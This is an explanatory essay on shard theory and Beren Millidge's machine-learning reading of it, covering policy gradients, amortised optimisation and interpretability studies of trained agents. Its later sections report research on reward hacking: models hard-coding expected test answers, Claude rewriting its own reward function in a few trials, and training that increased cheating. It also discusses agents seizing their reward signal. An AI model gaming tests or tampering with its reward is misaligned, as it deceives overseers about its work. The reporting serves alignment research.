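# Beren Millidge's machine-learning interpretation of shard theory

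## What shard theory claims and why Millidge restated it

Shard theory is an account of how learning from reward gives people and artificial agents their values. Quintin Pope, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), published it on 4 September 2022 in a post titled *The shard theory of human values*. They argued that this kind of learning leaves an agent with many dispositions, each active only in some situations, rather than the single goal that much earlier writing on AI had expected. They called these dispositions shards. In *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory* (2022), a short essay written three months later, Beren Millidge, a researcher in machine learning and computational neuroscience, tried to say what the theory would mean for an actual neural network.

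Shard theory belongs to AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue, but it starts from human beings. Pope explained why in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), where he compared two ways of copying an old painting. A photograph will match the original pixel for pixel. A painter's copy will be less exact, but it may capture features nobody thought to specify, such as the texture of the brushwork or the smell of the paint. Pope thinks human values are full of such features, so he would rather reproduce the process that forms those values than specify the values themselves. That plan only makes sense if brains and artificial networks learn in broadly similar ways. Pope believes they do, and he told the interviewer that minimising prediction errors and responding to reward account for most of human learning.

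### Reinforcement learning in outline

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a loop between an agent and its environment. The agent has a policy, a function that takes the agent's observations and returns an action. The environment responds with a new observation, and the loop repeats. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, such as 1 for reaching the end of a maze and 0 for everything else. In Murphy's formulation, the agent's goal is to choose the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over the whole run.

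In most current systems the policy is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. One run from input to output is a forward pass. If the agent has a fixed menu of actions, the pass ends with a score for each one, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

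probability of action a = exp(score of a) / sum of exp(score) over all actions

If the scores for "left", "right" and "wait" are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. If some part of the network then raises the score for "right" from 1 to 2, "left" and "right" are both at about 47% and "wait" is at 6%. "Left" has lost twenty percentage points although its score didn't change. Because the probabilities have to add up to one, raising the score of one action lowers the probability of all the others.

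Much of the dispute over shard theory depends on the distinction between training a policy and using it. During training, the agent acts, and a learning algorithm uses the resulting rewards to change the network's weights. Policy-gradient methods, the family that matters most for Millidge's essay, make actions more likely in proportion to the reward that followed. Once training ends, developers usually freeze the weights and deploy the policy. The network need not receive the reward as an input at any point, and a frozen policy will keep acting the same way if someone switches the reward off.

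Policy gradients are usually model-free, meaning the agent learns what to do without learning to predict the results of its actions. Model-based methods add a learned world model and can use it to plan. Developers also apply reinforcement learning to language models, which Murphy covers in a separate chapter. In that case, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text.

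### The baby and the juice

Pope and Turner based shard theory on three assumptions about the brain. First, the detailed wiring of the cortex starts out mostly random, so the genome cannot directly specify a value such as honesty. Second, the brain constantly trains itself to predict its sensory input. Third, the brain does reinforcement learning, using genetically specified reward circuits that respond to crude signals such as sugar on the tongue.

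Their main example is a baby near a pouch of apple juice. She happens to pick it up and sip, the sugar activates her reward circuitry, and her brain strengthens the computations that led to the sip. Working out which computations to strengthen is called credit assignment. She has little idea yet of the world beyond what she can see, so she acquires something close to a reflex that moves her arm towards a juice pouch when one is in the middle of her visual field. A pouch behind her back doesn't affect her behaviour.

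Later she has a rudimentary world model, which can represent that there is juice behind her. One day she happens to turn round, sees the pouch, and drinks by the old reflex. The reward also strengthens the turn that came before it, and links turning round to the thought that the juice is behind her. After enough repetitions, her reflexes develop into something that can steer her across a room towards juice she cannot see.

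That bundle is the juice-shard. Pope and Turner define a shard as the computations that influence decisions in certain contexts and were formed by similar past reinforcement. The term is broader than "value" in ordinary speech, since the theory allows for a doughnut-shard but few people would list doughnuts among their values. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary of the post, gives a more social example. When a person sees a friend smile, the reward circuitry fires, and the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet up or tell a joke, gain influence over later decisions.

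A person's many shards share one body, so conflicts between them have to be settled, which Pope and Turner described as a kind of bidding. When the juice-shard is active, it makes the child more likely to carry out plans that, according to her world model, end in juice, and it may make her less likely to carry out plans that do not. If the juice is in the kitchen and her father is in the garden, one shard pushes for the kitchen and another for the garden, but the resulting plan has to be coherent. Shards in this account bid for whole plans and do not have to act on single muscle movements, though the simplest ones more or less do.

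Bidding is a metaphor, and the post does not explain what in a network would carry it out. One commenter asked how many neurons make up a shard and whether neurons can move between shards during training. Another complained that the new vocabulary cut the theory off from existing research on the same ideas, which made it hard for people from other fields to contribute.

Others also tried to make the theory more precise. Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory*, an overview published in August, a few weeks before Pope and Turner's post, identified shards with subcircuits of a deep neural network. Lang (2023), in *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, advised readers to judge the theory's component claims separately instead of asking whether they agreed with "shard theory", because it did not yet make enough concrete predictions to be accepted or rejected as a whole.

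Udell's overview shows why the theory was hard to test. The simplest shards he describes are triggers attached to fixed routines, which nobody would call intelligent. The most complex foresee one another's moves and negotiate. He imagines someone who turns down the best law school that admits them because they expect it to feed an egotistical streak they dislike. On his reading, the person's other shards are denying the egotistical one reinforcement while they still can. This is an attractive explanation of something people do, but a reflex and a negotiator are very different things to look for inside a network, and finding one would be little evidence of whether the other exists.

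### Reward as reinforcement

Turner had set out a companion claim to shard theory in July 2022, in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that reward changes the network so that certain kinds of action become more likely in certain kinds of situation, and that what the trained agent pursues is a separate question. He was responding to the habit, shared by Murphy's definition, of saying that the agent's goal is to maximise reward. On that view, a very capable agent should care about reward above all and take control of the reward signal as soon as it can. Turner, who had written his doctorate on reinforcement learning, said he used to believe this.

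He made the opposing view precise by defining a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and, when it can't have both, reliably chooses reward over completing the task. Such an agent would choose reward with no pizza over pizza with no reward. Later writers usually call this reward-seeking. The definition covers only the agent's choices, so an agent could meet it without explicitly representing reward.

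Turner's main illustration is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Every press strengthens what the network was doing at the time, which was recognising and moving rubbish. Even if the robot later works out that the button changes its own weights, Turner sees no reason why it would try to press the button, because its decisions come from computations about rubbish, and pressing the button would turn it into an agent that no longer tidies up. He allows that reward-seeking could develop if thoughts about reward were already guiding behaviour when the reward arrived, but he doubts that an agent would usually start this way.

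Turner rejected the objection that training must eventually produce reward-seekers because it favours whatever gets the most reward. He replied that training favours many other things equally strongly. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly care about other things.

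This argument works as a rebuttal, but it supports a weaker claim than the one in Turner's title. It shows that high reward during training is compatible with several motives, including reward-seeking. To conclude that reward-seeking is unlikely, Turner needs a further premise about which computations form first, and he described his own model of that as weakly held. He also expected capable agents to have some secondary interest in reward, as many people seem to.

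Turner argued that the theorems guaranteeing convergence to a policy with maximal reward do not apply to realistic agents. In value iteration, a textbook method, the algorithm keeps a table of how good each state is and passes the value of a highly rewarding state back to every state that leads to it. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, an agent following the resulting policy would go and fetch it. The guarantee holds only if the algorithm takes every state into account, and an agent in the real world that tried every action would soon die. Turner conceded that his argument does not cover AIXI, an idealised agent that by definition searches for the plan with the most reward, but he called AIXI irrelevant to systems that anyone trains.

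Turner narrowed the essay twice in the following year or so. The original text described reward as strengthening the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he changed this to describe reward as making certain actions more likely in certain situations, because an update can also create something new. The correction matters for shard theory itself, because the story of the baby relies heavily on existing computations getting stronger. In September 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, including the widely used REINFORCE and PPO. His claim therefore no longer covers an agent that plans with a world model and a prediction of reward.

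A third caveat, which was in the essay from the start, is that Turner had not analysed what happens when reinforcement learning begins from a pretrained language model. In 2025 he wrote that he had not understood, in 2022, that pretraining could supply thoughts about reward from the outset. The robot argument depends on such thoughts being absent early in training, but a network pretrained on a large part of the internet has been trained on many mentions of reward before it receives any.

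### Millidge's two puzzles

Millidge knew both fields that the theory borrows from. His curriculum vitae lists a doctorate in machine learning and computational neuroscience at Edinburgh, followed by about a year and a half as a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford. When he arrived, his new unit, MRC BNDU, wrote in *A warm welcome to Beren* that he was especially interested in choice and action selection in the brain. From September 2022 he was head of research at Conjecture, an AI alignment company in London, where he worked mainly on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. His reading of shard theory relies heavily on the distinction between iterative and amortised inference, which he had applied to reinforcement learning in a 2020 paper.

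In a note at the top of the essay, Millidge wrote that he had spent a fair amount of time on the main shard theory posts and had a background in reinforcement learning and in the neuroscience of action and decision-making, but might still have misunderstood something. He asked readers to correct him. The essay appeared on his personal blog on 5 December 2022 and, with small additions, on the forum LessWrong on 3 January 2023.

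Millidge opened by admitting that shard theory had always seemed "slightly esoteric and confusing" to him, and traced the confusion to two questions. One was why an agent optimised for reward during training would, as Turner claimed, simply repeat the behaviour that had earned reward in the past rather than pursue reward itself. By the time he wrote, Millidge thought the answer obviously lay in the difference between amortised optimisation, which learns a mapping from situations to actions in advance, and direct optimisation, which searches for the best action when it has to act. He had published a separate post on that difference three days earlier.

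The other question was why a trained agent's behaviour should split into distinct shards, and why those shards should compete, even if the agent does repeat what worked. Millidge could not see what it would mean for shards to compete or form coalitions inside a neural network.

Pope and Turner's readers tended to treat the two ideas as a package, but neither implies the other. A network could have no tendency to seek reward and still have habits so entangled that nobody could find a juice-shard, because every weight contributes a little to every action. A network could also have separate parts, one of which seeks reward. Millidge's best guess was that the talk of shards amounts to empirical claims about how large networks become organised during training, which researchers could check by looking inside them.

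## The argument from how policies are trained

### Direct and amortised optimisation

Millidge resolved his first puzzle with the distinction between direct and amortised optimisation, which he took from Bayesian statistics and laid out in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022). In chess, a direct optimiser is a search program that builds a tree of possible moves and replies, scores the positions at the ends of the branches, and plays the move that leads to the best one. An amortised optimiser has already learned a function from positions to moves, and chooses a move with a single pass through it. It is called amortised because the large amount of computation needed to learn the function is spread over every later use.

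If s is the situation and a is an action, the two procedures are:

direct: choose the a with the highest predicted return in s, searching again for every s

amortised: draw a from f(s), where training has already fixed f

The search program needs only the rules of chess and a lot of computing power, and it may find a move unlike any it has played before. The amortised player would have to be trained on millions of games, and in an unfamiliar position it can only extrapolate from them. Extra computing power lets the search program look further ahead, but it brings the amortised player closer to the best guess its training data support, which may still be a poor move.

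Planning methods are direct and model-free methods are amortised, so Millidge thought shard theory mainly described amortised agents. He also wrote that a direct optimiser does pursue reward, which fits the limit Turner later put on his own claim.

### A policy-gradient update

The simplest policy-gradient rule, for an agent that acts once and then receives a reward, is:

change in weights = learning rate × reward × gradient of log(probability of the action taken)

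Moving the weights along the gradient raises the log-probability fastest, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. For example, if the policy's only weights are its actions' scores, the gradient is 1 minus the action's probability for the action taken, and the negative of the action's probability for every other action.

Suppose an agent can go left or right, and each action has a score of 0 and so a probability of 0.50. The agent goes left and receives a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 1, the score for left rises to 0.5 and the score for right falls to -0.5. The softmax then gives left a probability of 0.73. If the agent goes left again for the same reward, the probability rises to 0.82. If the reward had been zero, the scores and probabilities would not have changed.

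Suppose that going right would have earned a reward of 10. Neither update reflects this, because the agent never went right. It has only become more likely to go left. It still goes right 18% of the time, and the large reward would reverse the habit at once, but only after the agent had stumbled on it.

Reward is a multiplier in the update but does not appear in the softmax that picks the next action. This is why Millidge came to find Turner's point obvious. In a later comment, listed in the Alignment Forum's *All of beren's Comments + Replies*, he compared model-free agents to networks that learn by prediction. Such a network reaches low prediction error without reasoning about prediction error, and a model-free agent can likewise reach high reward without reasoning about reward.

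The update rule governs how the weights change but puts few limits on what they end up computing. For some problems the best way to produce a good answer is to search for it, so training an amortised function might build a direct optimiser inside it, which alignment researchers call a mesa-optimiser. Millidge thought this was a real possibility. He doubted, though with much uncertainty, that the networks of 2022 could contain a powerful one, because a forward pass has a fixed length and tree search needs repetition and branching.

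He made an exception for search spread over several passes, in which a network writes something down and reads it back later. He observed that the whole purpose of a scratch-pad is to pass information along. Developers now routinely train language models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so his main reason for doubt is now much weaker. A policy trained entirely by the rule above could learn to search for plans to get juice, or for plans to get reward.

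### Competing circuits and two alternatives

*An ML interpretation of Shard Theory* offers a hypothesis for the second puzzle, why behaviour should split into shards at all. Training tends to build several loosely coupled circuits in the network, each of which implements a behaviour that was rewarded in the past. During a forward pass, each circuit activates to the extent that the present situation resembles those in which its behaviour was rewarded. The circuits then compete by adding to the scores of actions, which pass through a softmax or something similar.

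Millidge was unsure how shards could form coalitions. He guessed that the early parts of two circuits might each activate the other circuit, so that the two would tend to become active together and might eventually merge. Circuits can also form a weaker kind of alliance without affecting each other, simply because their scores add. For example, if a juice circuit adds 1 to the score for going to the kitchen, and a circuit concerned with the child's father adds 1.5 to the score for going to the garden, the child has a 38% chance of going to the kitchen. If a warmth circuit also adds 1 to the kitchen's score, the chance rises to 62%.

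He then described two other ways a network could be organised. In the hypothesis above, the separate parts work in output space, each promoting a course of action. A network might instead do most of its computation in input space. It would first compare the situation with past rewarded ones and select an abstract action such as "eat the lollipop", then translate that into muscle movements. Any separate parts would be what Millidge called perceptual shards, each supplying its own interpretation of the situation.

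The other possibility is that the network is one big circuit with no separable parts, and each reward slightly changes the whole network and with it the probabilities of all the actions. Millidge thought this might well be correct. He concluded that shard theory makes two claims that could each be false: that the network does most of its processing in output space, and that its internals are fairly modular.

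### What the update rule leaves open

Some of this hypothesis does follow from the training method, because a softmax makes actions compete with each other even if the network is one big circuit. Competition between circuits also requires the network to contain separate circuits, which a softmax does not ensure.

The update rule also provides a basis for activation by similarity. Suppose a policy must either approach something or wait, with the score for waiting fixed at 0. It has one detector for juice and one for the child's father, each with a weight that starts at 0. The agent sees juice, approaches it and gets a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 1, the juice weight rises to 0.5 and the father weight stays at 0. If the agent later sees an unfamiliar carton that activates the juice detector at 60% strength, the score for approaching it will be 0.3. The habit carries over in proportion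 to the carton's resemblance to juice, as measured by the network's own detectors.

This network looks modular, with one weight for each attraction. A second network could have different detectors, one that gives 0.71 for either juice or father and another that gives 0.71 for juice and -0.71 for father. The same rewarded approach now raises both weights by about 0.35. The score for approaching juice is again 0.5, and the score for approaching the father is still 0 because the two contributions cancel. Given the same experiences, the two networks will behave identically throughout training, although every reward changes one weight in the first network and both in the second.

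So the same update rule and rewards can produce the same habits whether or not separate weights handle each habit. In a case this small, a researcher could recover the juice habit from the second network by adding the two weights together. Nobody can tell from the update rule whether a large network can be described as conveniently, so Millidge left that question to interpretability.

One of Turner's readers raised a related objection to his imagined training story for an AI that comes to value diamonds. The story seemed to need training to elaborate whichever shard was already successful, but the reader pointed out that in any single step, gradient descent strengthens everything that would have contributed to the rewarded result. The reader also suggested a way round this: successful subnetworks might take over the parts of unsuccessful ones early on, leaving them no room to grow. That would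 produce something like separate shards, but it is a further hypothesis about how large networks develop. Turner replied to a different part of the objection, writing that training is not a search for ever more rewarding policies, because what it reinforces depends on what the agent happens to try.

### Learned values and planning

Millidge also thought that shard theory conflated two ideas. In another essay he argued that any advanced agent will have to learn its utility function, the measure by which it ranks outcomes, because nobody could write one down in advance. His example was an AI meant to fill the universe with paperclips. If its utility depends on what it observes, paperclips count only while it is looking at them, so it would do best to spend its time staring at them. If its utility depends on its internal picture of the world, the designers must know beforehand how a superintelligence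 will represent a paperclip, and their formula will break whenever that representation changes.

An agent that learns to evaluate outcomes from examples will have fuzzy values shaped by its experience, much as shard theory describes. Millidge objected that this fuzziness has nothing to do with amortisation. A planner needs a learned evaluation even more than an amortised agent does, since it has to score futures that exist only in its world model. This seems right. The messiness of human values shows that people learned them, but it doesn't show that people are amortised agents rather than planners, because a planner could learn values just as messy.

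Planning against a learned evaluation is also dangerous, because a planner looks for whatever scores highest and so tends to find situations in which the reward model is wrong. Millidge expected a planner that pushed too far in this way to act incoherently, because its plans would be fitted to noise. One commenter replied that choosing the best plan under a broken utility function is still coherent, and that the agent might steadily pursue some bizarre goal. The commenter was right as a matter of logic, but how often a broken reward model would lead to steady pursuit of a strange goal rather than erratic behavior depends on the model's errors.

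The same issue came up when Turner criticised Eliezer Yudkowsky's well-known list of reasons to expect AI catastrophe. Turner argued that alignment does not require a function that grades plans reliably. Millidge answered that grading is sometimes unavoidable. An agent that has no existing behaviour to copy and cannot practise enough to learn by trial and error has to use its world model and optimise against some learned estimate of reward. Millidge was less worried than Turner about the result. He wrote that exploiting errors in a reward model is a form of overfitting, and that an agent could limit the damage by tracking its own uncertainty. Turner replied that he did not see himself as arguing against planning over a world model. They still disagree about whether safety depends on the quality of the grader.

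NickGabs, a reader of Millidge's essay, proposed a version of shard theory that includes planning. Reflexive shards bid directly for actions, such as licking a lollipop that is in view. Other shards bid for control of a local planner, which then carries out whatever the competing shards score highest. This version is closer than Millidge's circuits to Pope and Turner's account, in which shards bid for plans, and it fits the mostly amortised hybrid architecture that Millidge expected. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, already worked this way. One learned function suggested promising moves to a search, and another estimated the value of the positions the search reached.

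In a comment on Pope and Turner's original post, Fabien Roger wrote that their model was close to AlphaGo's, but with a collection of shards in place of the network that estimates value. He doubted that this replacement led to any predictions that did not already follow from "the value estimate is a neural network". Modularity would be one such prediction, if shard theorists committed to it.

When Millidge and Turner returned to planning in 2024, Millidge wrote that AI would end up combining search with amortised heuristics, and that most of the danger lay in such systems. Turner responded that direct optimisation had not worked at scale, and asked why that should change. He said he would call a planning agent reward-driven only if most of its ability came from the search. He pointed out that AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, still played extremely well with its search switched off.

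### Agents that start by predicting text

Millidge wrote that shard theory assumes advanced AI will consist entirely or mainly of a model-free agent trained on many different kinds of reward. He considered this "a fairly safe bet", since brains work in roughly this way and brain-inspired AI probably would too. He said the assumption would fail for a pure planner like AIXI, or for a program that repeatedly queries a general world model and receives no meaningful reward.

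Current language models fit neither the assumption nor the exceptions very well. Developers first train them to predict text and then apply reinforcement learning, usually by policy gradients. The training method is therefore still in use, but it now starts from a network that has already learned to predict text. One critic has called the class of agents covered by Turner's argument largely obsolete, which is too strong if it refers to the method.

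Text prediction is also amortised, since the network learns in advance a mapping from text to likely continuations, so the first half of Millidge's reading still applies. The second half is harder to apply because Pope and Turner define a shard partly by the reinforcement that formed it, and a language model acquires much of its ability before its first reward. For example, a circuit for polite refusal might have formed through training on text that contains polite refusals, with reward only making it more active.

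The starting point matters because policy gradients can only reinforce what the agent does. In the two-action example, suppose one action gives a reward of 2 and the other a reward of 1. If the better action has probability p, its score gains p × (1 - p) per trial on average. The gain is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1%, which is 25 times slower. A behaviour that pretraining has made common can become dominant long before a better but rare one has been reinforced much. The research group Geodesic studies such rich-get-richer effects in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* (2026), with attention to the properties a model already has when heavy reinforcement learning begins.

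Measurements of the weights suggest that reinforcement learning makes limited changes to a pretrained model. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that it altered only 5% to 30% of a model's parameters and left the rest effectively unchanged. The altered parameters were scattered through nearly all of the model's weight matrices, so their small number does not suggest that training grew compact shards. Runs with different training data also changed many of the same parameters, more than chance would predict, which would be surprising if each rewarded behaviour had its own part of the network.

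Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that a single dominant direction of change in the weights accounts for over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. That looks more like one broad adjustment than the formation of many new values. However, reasoning is a narrow target, and neither result rules out that training on very different rewards would produce separate changes in the weights. One LessWrong writer has proposed looking for such changes by sorting a model's updates into clusters and calling each cluster's characteristic change a shard.

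Even varied rewards might not favour shards. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to study when training selects for reasoning about reward over behaviour that earns reward without such reasoning. In the model, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, and enough diversity lets it dominate even if it starts out very rare. Intuitively, a habit suited to one task earns reinforcement only in that task, whereas working out what will be rewarded can earn it in all of them. A toy model cannot show how often this happens in practice, but it undercuts the assumption that many kinds of reward will produce many separate values, and weakens the step from Millidge's architecture to his shards.

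### How much of this was new

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, complained that shard theory was not a theory or even a hypothesis. He thought it mostly reframed machine-learning researchers' default assumption that a neural network is a set of heuristics. In his view, shard theorists were so eager to rebut the picture of AI as a rational maximiser that they had neglected the interesting question of how simple heuristics combine into agents that pursue goals. Another commenter saw the same gap in the theory, between reflexes and shards that negotiate.

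Turner replied that he had written about that question, though only once in any detail. He also rejected the comparison, because to him "heuristics" suggested a collection of shallow statistical functions, whereas shard theory was about how interlocking heuristics gradually build up intelligence and in what order. He added that he had burned out before getting past the introductory material, partly because people kept telling him that everyone already knew it. Theoretical work also seemed less important to him when he hadn't yet confirmed that real systems develop several situational shards, so he turned to experiments.

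In 2025 a commenter made a more generous version of Ngo's charge, saying that the good parts of shard theory basically explained policy gradients to the AI safety community, which had needed the explanation. Another commenter doubted that shard theory had done this, but thought people had neglected the idea of shaping an AI's goals by choosing rewards carefully. The second commenter also worried that broad claims of novelty were hiding a better scientific question, how far the outcome of reinforcement learning depends on what it happens to reinforce first. The two-action example is a simple case of such a dependence. The reader who criticised Turner's diamond story suspected that the dependence would shrink as networks grew, because each update to a very large network is small, but conceded that more training data might make up for this.

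## Evidence from inside trained networks and from tests of their behaviour

### What interpretability offered in 2022

Millidge thought interpretability could settle whether networks contain separable shards, but the evidence he found in 2022 was mixed. Chris Olah's studies of Inception V1, an image classifier, counted against separable shards. The network's early layers contain detectors for curves, and later layers combine these into detectors for fur and then for dogs. A feature in a higher layer tends to depend on many features below it, so the network has no obvious boundaries between shards. Millidge thought this was closer to the view that a network is one big circuit, although some branches did seem to specialise in particular kinds of image.

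Transformers, the architecture behind language models, looked more modular than image networks such as Inception V1. Researchers had isolated a circuit for induction, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text. After one mention of "Mrs Dalloway", for example, it predicts "Dalloway" the next time "Mrs" appears. Another circuit identifies indirect objects, so that "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" continues with "Mary". In *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory*, Millidge gave two reasons why transformers might be more modular. They have far more parameters, and each layer adds its result to a running total, whereas the layers of a deep image network build on each other multiplicatively. He also warned that researchers understood transformers much less well than Inception V1, so the circuits they had isolated may have been the easiest to find.

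Neither kind of evidence came from a network that had learned its behaviour from reward. Millidge knew of "almost zero studies" of reasonably large policy-gradient networks, the kind shard theory is about.

### A maze network with two goals

Turner's group published such a study the following year, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). It examined a network with 3.5 million parameters that other researchers had trained with PPO to find cheese in random mazes. During training the cheese was always in the five-by-five block at the top right, so going to the cheese and going to the corner were nearly the same thing. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the corner instead.

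The team collected about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge. Always guessing that the network would head for the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model that used three distances in the maze, including the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, was right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance mattered even after the team allowed for path length. They concluded that visible cheese nearby activates the pursuit of cheese, much as a juice pouch in front of the baby activates her reflex.

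The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a grid of activations that roughly maps the maze. Eleven of them appeared to track the cheese. To check, the team replaced the activations in these channels with ones recorded in another maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

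They then set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a large positive value. The network often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, though the edit worked less well far from the usual route to the corner. Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese.

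The team also recorded how the presence of cheese changed the activations. Subtracting this difference, the "cheese vector", made the network less likely to go to the cheese. Adding a similar vector for the corner made it more likely to go there. Doing both at once produced both effects, as expected of loosely coupled circuits. However, neither adding the cheese vector nor subtracting the corner vector had any effect, which is odd if each vector simply strengthens or weakens one motive.

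Turner wrote that his team had looked for shards and that he thought they had found them. The behavioural evidence is good. The network had at least two goals, and which one it pursued depended on the context. The evidence for shards inside the network is weaker. Eleven channels represent where the cheese is, and subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. This shows that later layers use the cheese's location, but not that a cheese circuit and a corner circuit promote rival moves. Millidge's perceptual shards would explain the results equally well. The network also doesn't fit neatly with Pope and Turner's definition, because the same rewards formed both goals.

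### Plans in a model-free agent

Millidge described shards as "cached behaviours". Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found a model-free agent that does more than repeat cached behaviours. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. It has no built-in world model, but it runs three rounds of internal computation before each move and carries its internal state forward to the next.

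The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the agent's plans from its activations. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. Their combined predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow from both ends at once, and the agent sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate, which suggests it used the time to improve its plan.

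To test whether the plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then added the probes' vectors to the activations to make the agent plan the long one. When the routes were for the agent itself, it took the long one 90% to 99% of the time, depending on which layer they edited, compared with roughly 30% with random vectors. When the routes were for a box the agent pushed, the success rate was 56% to 81%, compared with 4% to 32% with random vectors.

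A model-free training method can produce an agent that considers the future before it acts. Millidge had allowed for this, but doubted that a forward pass of fixed length had room for much search. The Sokoban agent has more room because it runs repeated rounds of computation. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a network without such a loop, though they leave open whether a generic agent in a generic environment would learn to plan. Their results don't show that the agent plans for reward, because solving the puzzle is also what earns reward in Sokoban.

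### Sparse updates and separable parts

Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning leaves most of a language model's weights effectively unchanged. In one respect, the weights that do change act as a unit, as a new circuit might. When the team repeated two training runs and let only those weights change, they got almost the same models, with over 90% of weights matching and slightly better average test scores.

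Reward does not seem to cause the sparse updates. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged, but as many as 91% when the examples were close to what the model would already have written. A preference-training method that the team classed as reinforcement learning changed over 90% of weights when its data were unfamiliar to the model. The count also depends on the team's choice to treat changes of up to 0.00001 as no change.

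Even a very sparse update doesn't necessarily create a separate circuit. In the earlier example of a network with two mixed detectors, each detector responds to both juice and the child's father. An update that changes only one weight, raising the first detector's by 0.5, therefore raises the scores for approaching juice and for approaching the father by about 0.35 each. A weight's effect depends on the rest of the network, most of which a sparse update leaves unchanged.

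Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the updates use nearly all the directions available in each weight matrix. This finding and the finding that a single direction accounts for almost all of the improvement in reasoning can both be true, because a count of directions includes those with very little effect. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the dominant part of the update changes linearly during training, which resembles one adjustment growing steadily larger, at least for reasoning.

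Parameter decomposition tests separability more directly. It tries to split a trained network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, with only a few components mattering for any given input. In the two-detector example, it could find a juice component that combines both weights. A network that splits up well like this would be separable even if none of its components matched particular neurons or layers. If most components mattered for nearly every input, that would favour the one-big-circuit view.

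In *Operationalizing the definition of a shard*, Jacob Drori drew on this work to suggest how to turn Pope and Turner's definition into code. He identified "contextually activated computations" with directions in weight space, and treated two reinforcement events as similar if their updates fell into the same cluster. He proposed finding the clusters with a sparse autoencoder, which learns to rebuild each update from a few entries in a large dictionary, and treating each entry as a shard.

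Drori listed three obstacles: storing the updates would take a lot of memory, the autoencoder might be too large to train, and a reasonably small number of entries might not be enough to rebuild an update. The sparsity that Mukherjee and colleagues found gave him some hope on the last point. However, the method needs updates that reuse the same patterns, which sparsity alone does not guarantee. If the method worked, it would show that training pushes the weights in recurring ways, but researchers would still have to check whether the resulting parts work separately when the model acts.

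A LessWrong writer argued in 2024 that researchers doing this kind of search are looking in the wrong place. The writer used "shard" more loosely, for a piece of the structure of the world, such as the role of a king. On this view, shards exist in the world and show up in the data, and training leaves their imprints scattered through the network. Studying weights to understand shards would be like studying a king's molecules to understand kingship. One commenter replied that scattered imprints only mean that researchers need a better way to describe the weights. Another thought the argument might hold for weights but not for activations, since a network has to detect when something is relevant, and its later computations can then all use one shared feature. Results from the maze network partly support both sides, since at least eleven places in the network tracked the cheese, but editing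 one activation was often enough to redirect it.

### Reward hacking and Turner's reply

Language models now often cheat on their training tasks, for example by hard-coding the answers a test expects instead of writing a working program. Many people took this reward hacking as evidence that reward was the target after all. Turner replied in 2025 that the term covers both specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, and reward optimisation, in which it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake. His 2022 claim was about reward optimisation, and he thought nearly all the observed cases were specification gaming.

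Turner cited an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, by gradual steps, to rewrite its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. He considered reward optimisers more likely than he had in 2022, but still predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning would not spontaneously produce one. To prove him wrong, a model would have to choose reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and also try to influence the reward signal itself.

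The distinction is sound, but it makes Turner's claim hard to test. If a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may be using "reward" loosely, repeating ideas about AI from its training data, seeking reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward in itself. Turner acknowledged that the same behaviour can come from different motives and that nobody had a reliable way to tell them apart.

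Another experiment from 2025 suggests that training can encourage cheating without rewarding it. Researchers prompted a language model to cheat, discarded every solution in which it did, and trained it on the honest ones with the prompt removed. The model then cheated more often, apparently because the honest solutions still contained reasoning about cheating. One commenter thought this was the kind of result one would expect given how policy gradients work. The result supports Turner's view that training strengthens whatever went into an output, but it doesn't show what goals the model has.

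### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

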